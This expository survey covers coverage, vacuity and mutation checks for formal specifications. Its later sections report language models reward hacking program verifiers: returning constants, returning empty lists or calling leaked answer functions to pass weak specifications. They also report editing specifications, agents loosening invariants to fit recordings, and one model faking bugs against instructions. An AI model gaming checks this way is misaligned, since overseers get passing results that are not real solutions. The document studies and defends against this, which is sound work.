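The simplest way to compute coverage is to run the model checker once for every state. For formulas in the branching-time logic CTL, each run takes time proportional to the system's size times the formula's length, so the total time grows with the square of the system's size. A circuit with 30 one-bit memory elements can have 2³⁰ states, so this method might need about a billion runs for each observed signal.

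Hoskote and colleagues avoided this with an algorithm that needs computation of the same order as a single model-checking run. It accepts only a restricted class of formulas, and Chockler and colleagues point out that it computes a different set of states from the one in the definition. Its answer depends on how the engineer writes the formula. For the tautology "acknowledge → acknowledge", it reports every state with acknowledge on as covered, although no flip could make a tautology fail. On the example device, the request formula covers the same two states, so an editor could replace a real requirement with an empty one and keep the same score. Hoskote's group argued that their set fits the intuition of coverage better. That may be true for ordinary properties, but the set is a poor way to detect weakening. Jayakumar, Purandare and Somenzi (2003), in *Dos and don'ts of CTL state coverage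 estimation*, later extended the algorithm to a larger part of CTL and used three case studies to derive advice on using it.

Chockler and colleagues proposed two algorithms that keep the original definition and accept all of CTL. For each subformula, one of them computes the set of state pairs (w, v) such that w satisfies the subformula after the observed signal is flipped in v. It starts with the individual signals, where the flip matters only for the observed signal and only when w and v are the same state. It then works up through the operators as an ordinary model checker does, keeping v fixed. A state v is uncovered if the set for the whole formula contains the pair (initial state, v). A single pass checks every mutant, but the data structure needs twice as many variables, which can make it far larger.

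Their other algorithm takes advantage of the mutants being nearly identical. It splits the states into two halves and treats the observed signal as unknown throughout one half. If the remaining values guarantee that the formula holds, no state in the unknown half is covered, and the algorithm can discard that half. Otherwise it simplifies the problem as far as the known values allow, splits the unknown half again and continues. The average time grows with the system's size multiplied by the logarithm of the number of states. For a billion states, this extra factor is about 30 rather than a billion. However, the average treats every on/off assignment of the observed signal across the states as equally likely, which isn't true of real circuits.

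In *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking*, written with Robert Kurshan of Bell Laboratories, Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues called both of their earlier algorithms unattractive, partly because neither extends to linear-time formulas like the ones used here. Their replacement adds two on-off variables to an existing model checker. One variable can trigger a flip at any step, and the other ensures that the flip happens only once. The part of the tool that looks for violations then reads the flipped value at that step. If it finds a violation, the state where the flip occurred is covered. The method needs the same order of computation as ordinary model checking, but they report no experiments.

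Flipping a value once can break a specification that survives flipping it on every visit, and vice versa. Suppose a device's acknowledge wire is always on. Flipping the wire on every visit breaks the specification F acknowledge, "there is an acknowledgement at some point", but flipping it once does not. A single flip breaks the specification "acknowledge is always on or always off", which still holds if the wire is flipped on every visit because it is then always off. Chockler and colleagues therefore define a third version, which flips the value on any selection of visits and includes the other two as special cases.

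### Which changes make sense

Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi argue that any coverage metric for model checking should respect two distinctions that earlier work had ignored. One is between state-based and logic-based changes. A state-based change affects a signal in a single state, as in Hoskote's method. In a circuit, this can also redirect transitions, because the circuit's state is the set of values in its memory elements. Flipping one of those values turns the state into a different one, so every transition that led to the old state now leads to the new one, and the old state becomes unreachable.

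A logic-based change fixes a signal to on or off in every state, much like a common hardware fault in which a wire is stuck at one value. It also requires far fewer mutants, because their number depends on the number of signals, not the number of states. The circuit with 30 memory elements has 60 mutants to check instead of a billion.

These mutants can also be easier to interpret. If the engineer fixes the acknowledge wire to on in the example device, the request formula still holds. A manufacturer could therefore replace all the acknowledgement circuitry with a wire that never turns off and still meet the specification. The two surviving mutants in the table come from the same weakness, but an engineer looking at either one would see only an occasional stray acknowledgement.

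The other distinction is between the system and its environment, since a mutant should change only what the system controls. Suppose the engineer flips the request wire in the state where both wires are off. The mutant then contains an unacknowledged request, so the request formula fails and the state counts as covered. That would raise the formula's coverage from 50% to 75%, although the device doesn't control when requests arrive.

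If coverage is measured by deleting states, no universal specification covers any state. A universal property must hold on every behaviour, and all the linear-time formulas in this field are universal. Deleting a state can only remove behaviours, so it can never make a universal property fail. Even the empty system satisfies every universal property, because it has no behaviour that could violate one.

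Chockler and colleagues think this result is reasonable for a closed system, one without inputs. A designer who wants such a system to do something, rather than only avoid errors, has to include an existential requirement, such as that at least one possible behaviour contains an acknowledgement. An open system, which receives inputs, has some protection because it must respond to whatever the environment sends. An engineer may not delete a state that the environment can force the system to enter. In the example device, the environment can force the system into any of the four states by choosing when to send requests, so none of them can be deleted.

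### Removing behaviour and checking for vacuity

The same problem arises when engineers borrow measures from software testing. The natural way to test whether a specification depends on one branch of an "if" statement is to disable that branch, but the resulting mutant has fewer behaviours than the original, so it satisfies every universal specification that the original satisfied.

In their 2003 paper on formal verification, Chockler and colleagues solve this by combining the two kinds of check. They call a part falsity covered if changing it makes the specification fail, and vacuity covered if the specification still holds after the change, but only vacuously. Their example is a scheduler with the requirement G(grant₁ → F grant₂), which means that whenever the first user gets a grant, the second user eventually gets one too. Removing the state in which the first user gets its grant leaves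 the formula true, but only because its condition never occurs, so the specification did depend on that state.

The scheduler also has a state that gives the second user an extra grant. If an engineer removes this state or flips its grant signal, the specification still holds non-vacuously, because the requirement doesn't link the number of grants that the two users receive. Chockler and colleagues take this as a hint that the requirement may be imprecise, though it might also be what the designer wanted.

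They also show how to check many program mutants together. The tool adds a variable, mut, that starts with any value from 1 to the number of lines and keeps it. It rewrites each line i so that the program skips it when mut equals i. The resulting model contains every mutant, and the model checker finds the values of mut for which the specification becomes vacuous. For a program with 1,000 lines, mut needs only ten bits.

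### A cruise control with every line covered

Coverage matters to regulators as well as designers. DO-333, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace certain test-coverage measurements with formal proof if they can show that the proof covers the software. This is one motivation for *Specification quality metrics based on mutation and inductive incremental model checking*, a study by Todorov, Taha and Boulanger of embedded software at the French car manufacturer PSA.

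An existing method finds an inductive validity core, which is a minimal set of program lines sufficient for the proof. A program may have several cores. Suppose a program consists of the lines "x = y or z", "y = true" and "z = not y", and the property is that x is always true. The first two lines prove it, but so do the first and third, since "y or not y" is always true. Only the first line belongs to every core. An earlier result shows that deleting one line at a time and checking whether the proof fails identifies exactly the lines that belong to every core. In this program, the other two lines look uncovered because each can replace the other in the proof. Low coverage can therefore come from redundancy in the system rather than from a weak specification.

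Todorov and colleagues wanted to measure coverage within individual lines of code. Their tool makes small edits such as changing "or" to "exclusive or", > to ≥, or the condition of an "if" statement to "true". One of their example programs outputs b, where b = a₁ if a₁ > 0 or a₂ < 0, and b = a₂ otherwise. They generated 22 mutants of it and added properties one at a time.

| Property added | Mutants killed so far, out of 22 |
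|---|---|
| b equals a₁ or a₂ | 5 |
| if a₁ > 0, then b = a₁ | 14 |
| if a₂ < 0, then b = a₁ | 16 |
| if a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≥ 0, then b = a₂ | 22 |

The line-based method already reported 100% coverage after the second property, but eight mutants survived, including one that always returns a₁. Read from the bottom up, the table also shows the effect of deleting the properties one at a time, starting with the last. Every proof would still succeed, but the number of killed mutants would fall from 22 to 16, 14 and 5.

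The other three properties imply the first, so deleting it from the full set would not weaken the specification or change the score of 22. But those three essentially restate the program's "if" statement. To kill every mutant, the specification had to become about as detailed as the code. This might be fine for a safety-critical calculation, but it is the same loss of abstraction that made the tableau comparison unattractive.

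The industrial case was a cruise control program of 1,250 lines in Lustre, a language for embedded systems. Its safety properties came from high-level requirements, and both line-based methods marked every line as necessary for the proof. With every kind of mutation enabled, the properties killed only 39% of the mutants. Some of the survivors revealed "if" branches that no property constrained. Todorov and colleagues conclude that the properties need strengthening, which seems right for those branches, but they don't say how many of the other survivors pointed to a missing requirement and how many were harmless.

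Running time was less of an obstacle than earlier work suggested. The mutation tool submits the original program once, replaces one line at a time, and reuses facts from the original proof when they still hold. On 22 benchmark programs, checking all the mutants took about as long as finding a validity core in 59% of cases, longer in 36% and less time in 5%. The comparison favours mutation somewhat, because the mutation tool ran on six processor cores and the search for a validity core cannot run in parallel.

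### Too many survivors to review

Ben-David, Chockler and Kupferman report in *Attention-based Coverage Metrics* that industrial tools had only partially adopted coverage checks, partly because the number of surviving mutants is typically overwhelming. In their experience, the length of the list engineers had to read was the main obstacle to adopting even efficient algorithms. If many of the surviving mutants are false alarms, engineers may start to ignore coverage reports altogether.

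Ben-David and colleagues suggest concentrating on changes to signals the designer paid attention to. Ideally the designer would grade every value from −1 for "very intentionally false" to 1 for "very intentionally true", with 0 for "don't care". Since designers don't normally record this, they propose two approximations. Both assume that designers change a signal only when they have a reason to, which fits the practice of avoiding unnecessary switching to save power.

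The first approximation, stuttering coverage, flips a signal throughout a block of consecutive states in which it keeps its value. Suppose the property is G(request → F acknowledge) and the acknowledge signal stays on for three steps after a request. Flipping the signal in any one of those steps leaves it on in the other two, so all three mutants survive and raise false alarms. Flipping it in the whole block removes the acknowledgement and breaks the proof, which eliminates those false alarms.

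They tried this on a model of a PCI bus, which connects components inside a computer. One of its more than 100 properties requires that if a unit has permission to use the bus and no transaction is running, a transaction eventually starts. The tool found an uncovered transaction lasting from cycle 9 to cycle 17, which the older method would have reported as nine separate survivors, one for each cycle. Even the single report is only moderately informative, since the property survives because other transactions follow.

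The second approximation looks for signals that change at least once in every window of k steps, and reports a signal if holding it constant leaves the specification true. A signal that changes often without affecting any requirement is more suspicious than one that rarely changes. Both approximations can run as ordinary model-checking problems, and they return one signal at a time so that the engineer can fix the specification before looking for the next. Ben-David and colleagues had not yet measured how much the approximations shorten the list of signals on a large design.

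Chockler and colleagues had earlier suggested showing engineers an example instead of a percentage. Alongside the interesting witness from the vacuity check, the tool would produce a behaviour that passes through as many uncovered states as possible. An engineer could then judge whether anyone meant to leave that behaviour unconstrained. Chockler and colleagues were unsure whether designers should aim for high coverage, since a specification can't be both complete and abstract.

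### Changing the specification instead

Vacuity and coverage are more closely related than they may appear. Suppose q is an output that nothing else in the system M depends on. Write at_s for a formula that is true only in state s, and ⊕ for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two sides is true. Then:

M with q flipped in s satisfies φ exactly when M satisfies φ[q ← q ⊕ at_s].

The left side describes a mutated system and the right side describes a mutated specification. Ben-David and colleagues use this kind of translation to check a block of flips by rewriting the formula.

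A vacuous pass leads to zero coverage. If q does not affect φ in M, then replacing q with any other formula, including q ⊕ at_s, leaves the result unchanged, so no state is covered with respect to q. However, zero coverage does not imply a vacuous pass. If a device acknowledges in two different states during every cycle, flipping the value of acknowledge in just one of them leaves G F acknowledge true, so neither state is covered. But replacing acknowledge with "false" everywhere makes the formula fail, so the pass is not vacuous.

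Kupferman, Li and Seshia (2008), in *A theory of mutations with applications to vacuity, coverage, and fault tolerance*, treat both checks as part of one theory and use the relations between mutations to find tighter specifications. Some mutations are more severe than others, and checking a severe one first can save work. If the request formula survives when the acknowledge wire can take any value at any step, it must also survive when the wire is stuck on or stuck off, because the free wire already includes those behaviours. Those two checks can then be skipped. A surviving mutant can also suggest a stronger specification, through the translation above. The original system satisfies both φ and the translated formula, and requiring both is at least as strong as requiring φ alone.

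A more direct method is to strengthen the specification slightly and repeat the proof on the unchanged system. If the stronger version also passes, the original allowed something the system never does. A vacuity check is an extreme version of this method that replaces part of the formula with the constant that makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy. Smaller changes can reveal weaknesses that the extreme ones miss. Trying stronger temporal operators, as Purandare and Somenzi suggested, would expose the loosening that left coverage at 100%, though the engineer may have loosened the formula deliberately.

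Mutating the specification can also miss a weakness that mutating the program finds. The ladder program's only postcondition was `result >= 0`, which accepts a program that always returns 0. The original program violates the stronger condition `result > 0` when a ladder needs no new rungs, and `result == 0` when it needs some. Because both mutants fail, the postcondition appears as tight as possible, even though it lacks a requirement involving the heights of the rungs. Changing the comparison operator can't add that requirement.

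### Testing the specifications of verified software

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu et al., 2024) adapted these ideas to specifications in Dafny. Its premise is that nobody can prove a specification correct, since the proof would need another specification to compare it with, and that developers had relied on careful reading. IronSpec combines automated sanity checks, a method for writing tests of a specification, and mutation of the specification. It exposed the ten specification bugs mentioned earlier, in systems that already had machine-checked proofs. This is fairly strong evidence that testing a specification can find errors that verification misses.

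A simple way to test a specification is to write down a wrong output that it must reject. Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to be in ascending order, to have the same length as the input, and to contain the same set of values. For the input 0, 0, 1, it accepts the wrong output 0, 1, 1 because it does not check how often each value occurs. Most random mutants of a sorting program would produce more obvious errors, so a high kill rate could easily hide this gap.

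Such tests can also help to detect later weakening. If a tester records that an acknowledgement six steps after a request is unacceptable, the test passes under G(request → X acknowledge) and fails if someone changes X to F. The system's behaviour doesn't affect the result, because the test compares the specification with a fixed example. This works only if the person changing the specification can't also change the tests, and it misses any weakening that nobody has written an example for.

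Random testing can supply some of the examples. Proofs and Intuitions' *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* applies a 25-year-old technique to specifications that language models wrote in Lean. The technique automatically generates many inputs and looks for one that violates a stated property. Testing also flagged missing requirements in about 10% of the published, human-written specifications in widely cited benchmarks for verified programming. A benchmark with such gaps may count incorrect programs as correct.

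The same post warns about the opposite fault, giving the example of a specification that defines the correct output as whatever merge sort produces. A better one requires the output to be in ascending order and have the same elements as the input, and leaves the algorithm open. For a list of integers, both specifications accept the same output, so they kill the same mutants, and only someone reading them would see a reason to prefer the second.

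## Language models rewarded for passing a program verifier

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces many answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A program verifier is a convenient scoring rule because it gives a definite verdict without a human judge. But the reward depends on the written specification, so if it is weak, a model can learn to satisfy the specification without solving the problem.

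Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), describes a training run in which this happened.

### A training run in Dafny

The tasks came from a collection of 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs). Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues assembled it for *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025) to test "vericoding", their term for having a model write a program and a proof that it meets a given specification. Tan started with tasks adapted from APPS, a set of Python programming problems for which a language model had written Dafny specifications. There were 618 tasks for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt contained an English description, the specification and a method with an empty body.

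The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It wrote eight programs for each training task, and each program received one of three rewards:

- 1 if it compiled, verified and passed a check for cheating
- 0.1 if it compiled and passed the cheating check but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

The cheating check rejected any program whose `requires` or `ensures` clauses differed from the original. It also rejected programs that used commands such as `assume false`, which make Dafny accept a program without a real proof.

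The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 after 430 updates. It fell to 0.539 by update 500, while the reward on the training tasks reached 0.752. Programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit, so these figures are not pass rates. A reward of 0.581 means that between 53% and 58% of the programs verified. The starting reward of 0.022 is consistent with no program verifying.

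To find out where the gains came from, Tan read the programs that the training software had logged for five validation tasks. Five tasks can show how the model earned its reward, but they are too few to show how often it used each method. The verified programs were often very short, and the model soon began writing nearly the same text at every checkpoint. Tan found two main faults in the tasks: some specifications were too weak, and others contained the answer. The partial credit also encouraged programs that compiled but did little else. Testing on held-out tasks did not reveal the problem, because those tasks had the same faults.

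### Returning zero

One logged task, Cowbell Packing, had the precondition `ValidInput(n, k, L)` and the postcondition `result >= 0`. The model's entire solution was `result := 0`. Dafny accepted it, and training rewarded the model for it. The ladder program had the same weak postcondition, but researchers substituted the constant by hand as a demonstration.

The training method, GRPO, scores each of the eight programs written for a task by subtracting the group's average reward from the program's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two programs return 0 and verify, while the other six are real attempts at an algorithm that compile but that Dafny cannot prove. The average reward is 0.325, so the two constant programs score about +1.7 and the six real attempts about −0.6. The next update makes the model more likely to write programs that return 0 and less likely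 to write real attempts.

A vacuity check, which tests whether each part of a formula affects the result, finds nothing wrong with this postcondition. The postcondition's only part is the comparison, and replacing that with `false` makes verification fail. If the check covers the whole contract, it reports that the precondition doesn't affect the result, since the program returns 0 for invalid inputs too. That hints that the program ignores its input, but a good program that handles every input would produce the same report.

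Mutating the program is more informative. The program still verifies if it returns 1, or any other non-negative constant, instead of 0. Strengthening the specification to `result == 0` also shows that the postcondition is too weak, because the program satisfies the stronger version. However, this strengthening succeeds only because the program always returns 0. A correct solution returns different values for different inputs, so it would fail `result == 0`, and the original postcondition could look reasonably tight. Mutation doesn't have this limitation, since a correct solution with 1 added to its output would still satisfy the original postcondition.

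The weakness can also be detected without a program. Silva and colleagues ask Dafny to prove that a specification allows at most one output for each input. This is impossible for Cowbell Packing, because its specification accepts both 0 and 1 for the same input. Such a pair of outputs shows that the specification is weak. An earlier checker could only prove that a specification was strong, so a failed proof might only have meant that the solver stopped before finding one.

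### Calling a function that contains the answer

In another logged task, the model had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The specification defined a function, `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`, as ab − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal that function's value. The model's solution just called the function. Tan calls this specification leakage.

This result is fine for someone who wants a correct program. The specification allows exactly one output for each input, the program returns it, and a mutant that adds 1 fails. But the exercise was supposed to make the model write the calculation itself, and the model did not have to. Bursuc and colleagues partly prevent this by using ghost functions, which a specification can refer to but a running program cannot call.

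So the rise in validation reward reflects both wrong programs and programs that are correct but trivial. The five logged tasks can't show the proportion of each.

### Sorting a list by returning nothing

Bursuc and colleagues give an example where the specification looks much more substantial. The task, written in Lean, is to sort a list l and remove duplicates. The specification requires the result to be in ascending order and, for every value x:

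x ∈ result ⟺ (x ∈ l ∧ x occurs exactly once in result)

A language model submitted a program that always returns the empty list, and Lean accepted its proof. The specification required that x be in the output list if and only if x occurs there exactly once. The empty list satisfies this because both conditions are false for every x.

The specification accepts any ascending list without repeats whose values all come from the input. The sample in the task file has six distinct values, so the specification accepts 2⁶ = 64 outputs, only one of which is right. The mistake is in how the conditions are grouped. A correct version would require that the result and l contain the same values and, separately, that no value occurs twice in the result.

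This time a vacuity check on the submitted program gives a warning. The equivalence holds whatever formula replaces "x ∈ l", because its other conditions are always false. "x ∈ l" is the only part of the specification that mentions the input, so an engineer who saw the warning would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

But the warning disappears for a correct program. Suppose the program returns every distinct value of l in ascending order. Replacing "x ∈ l" with "true" still makes no difference, because x is in the result exactly when it occurs there once. Replacing it with "false" would require the result to be empty, so the proof fails and "x ∈ l" counts as affecting whether the proof succeeds. The check has to try both constants because a formula on one side of an equivalence has both polarities. A team that tested this specification only on a correct program would see no warning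 until somebody submitted the bad program.

Mutating the program gives the opposite pattern for this task, as the table shows.

| Specification | Program | Vacuity check on the postcondition | Small changes to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| `result >= 0` | returns 0 | no warning | returning 1 survives |
| `result >= 0` | correct | no warning | adding 1 to the output survives |
| Sort and deduplicate | returns the empty list | "x ∈ l" plays no role | returning any other fixed list fails |
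| Sort and deduplicate | correct | no warning | dropping the largest value survives |

Any other fixed list contains a value that some inputs lack, so the specification looks tight around the program that exploits it. Checking mutated specifications against the correct program can help. Replacing "x occurs exactly once in result" with "true" gives "x ∈ result ⟺ x ∈ l", which the correct program satisfies. The conjunction of this formula and the original is exactly the intended specification.

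Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each combination of language and source in the benchmark, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated. The sample was small and included only solved tasks, where weak specifications are probably overrepresented because they are easier to satisfy. Some of the weak specifications came from the original sources, and others arose in translation. In one case, a Dafny specification used helper functions that had no bodies, and the model translating it into Verus gave two of them bodies that always return the word "dummy".

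### Filtering the tasks

Tan then removed the faulty tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark from 0 to 3 for difficulty, faithfulness to the English description, and leakage of the answer. Tan kept the 1,149 tasks that were reasonably faithful and not trivial, tolerating some leakage. The filter kept the smallest share of tasks from APPS, 196 of the 677 in this set (the first run had used 883), or 29%, compared with 58% of the tasks from other sources. Because the filter also removed tasks for being too easy, these numbers do not show how many specifications were weak.

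Training on the filtered tasks went much less well. The validation reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. Tan argues that the filtered tasks provide a more faithful reward but a sparser one. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so a task on which all eight programs get the same reward teaches it nothing. Leaving partial credit aside, if each program succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of K programs contains both successes and failures is:

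1 − p^K − (1 − p)^K

With eight programs, this is about 99% when p is 50%, but only 8% when p is 1%. A weak specification can therefore inflate the score and, by making success easier, supply a larger share of the training signal, at least until the model solves the task every time.

This plausibly explains the slow learning, but the drop in reward does not measure how much of the original 0.581 came from exploitation. The filtered tasks were also harder by design, and Tan changed the answer format at the same time.

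Tan then switched to a larger, 30-billion-parameter model and gave it up to four attempts at each task, showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of validation tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% afterwards. The thesis's abstract describes an improvement from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% is the smaller model's average reward after one attempt, not a pass rate. Tan acknowledges that too much changed between the runs for a controlled comparison. The larger model did not become good at repairing its proofs, since 87 of its 90 successes in the logged validation runs came on the first attempt.

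### Exploiting a specification and editing it

In Cowbell Packing, the model exploited a weak specification without changing it. A model can also edit the specification so that its program passes. Comparing the submitted specification with the original can block such edits, but it cannot reveal weaknesses in the original. Tan defines a "hack rate" as the share of verified programs for which the model changed the specification or used a forbidden shortcut, so returning 0 for Cowbell Packing does not count as a hack.

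Edits received a reward of 0 in Tan's first run and −0.5 in the run with the larger model. The difference matters because GRPO compares rewards within a group. Programs that did not compile also received 0, so if every other program in the group failed to compile, the update in the first run did nothing to discourage the edit. With −0.5, the edit scores below those programs. Neither rule affects a program that exploits the specification as written.

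*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model can pass the verifier dishonestly. The model can change the specification, by weakening a postcondition or strengthening a precondition, or it can assume what it was supposed to prove. The training environment extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original to detect any clause that the model added, dropped or altered.

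Such a comparison also has to cover definitions. Tan's list of protected parts includes the method's signature and its `requires` and `ensures` clauses, but not the predicates those clauses use. Going by that list, a model might have kept the clause `requires ValidInput(n, k, L)` and redefined `ValidInput` as `false`, so that no input was allowed. Tan does not describe any model doing this. The answer format in the later runs makes this harder, because the model supplies only the missing pieces of a fixed file.

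When the model writes the specification itself, there may be no original to compare it with. *Re:Form* rewarded a model for writing specifications that Dafny could verify against existing code, and the model started writing weak ones that passed trivially. Where a reference specification exists, *Re:Form* tests whether the generated postcondition implies the reference one for every input the reference allows. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for `ensures true` or `requires false`, because otherwise an empty specification that verifies could earn more than a serious attempt that fails. That rule catches only the extreme cases and would miss a weak postcondition such as `result >= 0`. *SpecRL* also uses tests to reward more complete specifications.

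### Agents that loosen a model to make it fit

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes editing outside training runs, in AI coding agents that write specifications for existing software. The agents produce a model of how the software behaves and a set of invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state the model can reach. A model checker then searches for violations. The system, also called Specula, found 249 bugs in 48 open-source projects.

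To check that the model matches the software, the agents record what the running software does and test whether the model allows it. This test can only show that a model is too strict, because a model that allowed everything would pass. Cheng and colleagues report that agents trying to pass such a test may weaken invariants or adjust the model just to fit the recordings. They don't say how often this happens.

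In one example, an agent changed a model of Kudu-Raft, which keeps copies of a log consistent across several servers, to make it fit a recorded run of the system. A server should delete entries from the end of its log only if they conflict with the leader's, but in the changed model it always overwrote the end of its log. The recording then passed, but a delayed message could delete an entry that the system had already committed. Specula caught this by checking the model against an invariant that requires servers to agree on committed entries. A model that is too strict fails on the recordings, while one that is too loose is likely to violate an invariant.

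That second check depends on the invariants being correct, and the agents may revise those too. They did so in 36 of the 48 projects. Specula requires agents to cite evidence that the old invariant was wrong, so these revisions were not necessarily harmful, or even weakenings. For example, an agent had assumed that the two gateways of a network link were never both on standby. The model checker found one legitimate exception after another, and it took four revisions to get the invariant right. Cheng and colleagues say, based on their experience rather than a measured rate, that agents usually judge such cases correctly when they have to give evidence.

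Instructions alone were less reliable with a weaker model. Specula forbids agents from faking a bug by forcing the running software into an illegal state. Claude Opus 4.8 never did this in the tests, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it for 6 of 39 false positives.

### Specifications that follow a faulty program

A model can also write a specification that accepts a faulty program even when the model has not been rewarded for passing the verifier. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models the English statement of a programming-contest problem and a C program meant to solve it. They asked for a formal specification that would check the program against the statement, then ran the verifier Frama-C on the program and specification. All 903 programs in this part of the study were wrong, so each should fail verification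 against a faithful specification. The prompts did not mention that the programs were wrong.

| Model | Faulty programs that verified | Misled specification | Weak specification | Faithful specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 (9.2%) | 48 | 35 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 (3.7%) | 27 | 6 | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 (7.6%) | 36 | 33 | 24.3% |

A misled specification describes what the faulty program does instead of what the problem requires, while a weak one is too permissive to expose the error. Most of the remaining specifications were syntactically invalid, wrong in some other way or impossible to classify.

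The low overall rates partly reflect how hard it is to prove anything about complicated code. Across the three models, the verifier accepted only 5 of 921 specifications for programs with nested loops, compared with 60 of 216 for programs without branches or loops. If models get better at proofs without following the requirement more faithfully, they might also accept more of the complicated faulty programs. However, Wang and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, which may have made the specifications worse.

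The verifier directly determines the number of accepted programs, but the split between misled and weak specifications is less certain. Wang and colleagues made this split by running each program on test cases while checking the specification, and the resulting labels agreed only moderately with human judgement. The test is also poorly suited to verified programs, because a program that provably meets its specification should rarely violate it when run, except on inputs that the precondition excludes.

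A specification that copies the program is easier to prove. One problem asks for the number of cells in a rhombus of order n, which starts as a single cell and gains a ring of cells at each step. A correct program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only this code, it wrote a specification containing the same formula, which verified immediately. When it also saw the problem statement, it followed the statement and defined the count step by step, and the verifier could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula in the code. Across 500 correct programs and all three models, 22.7% of specifications verified when the models saw only the code, and 18.5% when they also saw the requirement. A team that chose its method by verification rate would therefore choose the one that leaves out the requirement.

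Letting the models revise their specifications, with up to three rounds of feedback from the verifier and a language model acting as judge, raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25.0% to 29.5%. But GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. The models could not reliably tell whether a failed proof meant that the specification needed repair or that the program had a bug.

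Vacuity checks and mutation do little to detect a specification that repeats a program's error, because the specification can still match the program exactly. Suppose the rhombus program wrongly returned 2n(n + 1) + 1, and a model copied that formula into the specification. The specification would allow exactly one output for each input, replacing the equation with `false` would break the proof, and any mutant with a different output would fail. According to the problem statement, a rhombus of order 1 has one cell, but the formula gives five. Checking the specification against that example would expose the error.

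## Vero: restoring the original specifications before grading

Tan's training software compared each submitted specification with the original and rejected any program that had changed it. A grader can instead ignore the submitted specification and restore the original. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in a benchmark of 43 software repositories written in Lean. Thirteen are translations of verified projects in Dafny, Verus and Coq (another proof assistant), and the other 30 come from ordinary Python libraries. The 43 repositories contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications.

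In the main version of the task, an AI agent has 90 minutes to write a repository's functions and prove that they meet every specification. In the other version, it receives reference programs and writes only the proofs. The best agent in the August 2026 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87% of the specifications in the main version. It solved only 27 repositories, because a single missing proof leaves a repository unsolved.

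Each specification is a statement about an arbitrary implementation p, which is any complete set of the repository's functions. In a small banking example, the specification is that for every account number and ledger, if the account does not exist yet, creating it gives it a balance of 0. An agent has to prove this statement for the p it wrote.

### Putting the original back

The agent works in a copy of the whole repository and can change any file in it. Markers in the files enclose the regions meant for its programs and proofs. When the agent finishes, the grader extracts the text inside those regions, inserts it into a fresh copy of the original repository and compiles the result. This discards any changes the agent made outside the regions.

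An agent might weaken the banking specification so that a new account only needs to have some balance, and then prove the weaker version. In the rebuilt repository, Lean checks that proof against the original specification, which requires a balance of 0, and rejects it unless it also proves the original.

Copying also restores the predicates each clause depends on, which Tan's list of protected parts left out, and the grader doesn't have to decide which changes were harmless. Two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, left 360 scratch files in their working copies, mostly for looking up existing theorems or trying out proofs. The grader discarded these files.

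This version of the old-specification test uses the original S in every round. It requires someone to keep a copy of S that the agent cannot access.

An agent can still assume what it should prove. Lean lets a user declare an axiom, a statement that it accepts without proof, so the grader lists the axioms behind each theorem and allows only the three standard ones. It rejected 368 results for using other axioms, about 1.7% of all results from the four agents in both versions of the task. The most common cause was a Lean command that checks a claim by running compiled code, which requires trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. GPT-5.5 used this command to show that converting each of 58 numbers to a character and back recovers the number. That claim is true, so a rejection for using other axioms does not show that an agent tried to cheat.

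### Unchanged words with a different meaning

Restoring a specification's text does not always restore its meaning. A specification for sorting might require each element of the output to be less than or equal to the next. The meaning of "less than or equal to" depends on a definition of ordering for that type of data, which Lean looks up when it compiles the specification. If somebody adds a definition under which any two values count as being in order, every list satisfies the specification, even though its text is identical to the original.

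The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who announce proofs, warns of the same problem in mathematics. A user can override the standard definition of the natural numbers and then prove a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

Vero's grader cannot forbid new definitions, because agents need them to write programs. Instead, it screens them using fixed rules and, for many of the doubtful cases, a language model. Screening is a weaker safeguard than restoring the original text, because a new definition has no original and the screen has to classify it as legitimate or not.

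During development, Ye and colleagues also found a submission in which the function covered by the proofs was not the function that would run. The running function was a real shortest-path algorithm whose output matched the reference program's on 20,440 generated graphs, so testing would not have exposed the substitution. A stronger specification would not have helped either, because the proofs never applied to the running code. Ye and colleagues changed the grader to reject such submissions.

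Lean's comparator tool protects meaning in another way, by comparing the compiled statements and their definitions. According to the Lean Language Reference, this also catches changes of notation. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) used comparator at Google, where teams of AI agents searched for quantum programs that need fewer resources. The agents could edit their own files, but a program counted only if an external verifier confirmed that the target theorems, their definitions and the permitted axioms were unchanged. For one arithmetic function, the agents found a program that needs less than 1/290 of the resources of the best published version. No existing quantum computer can run programs that large, so confidence in the results depends heavily on the specification. Shirobokov and colleagues say that researchers therefore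 need to review only the specification, before the search begins.

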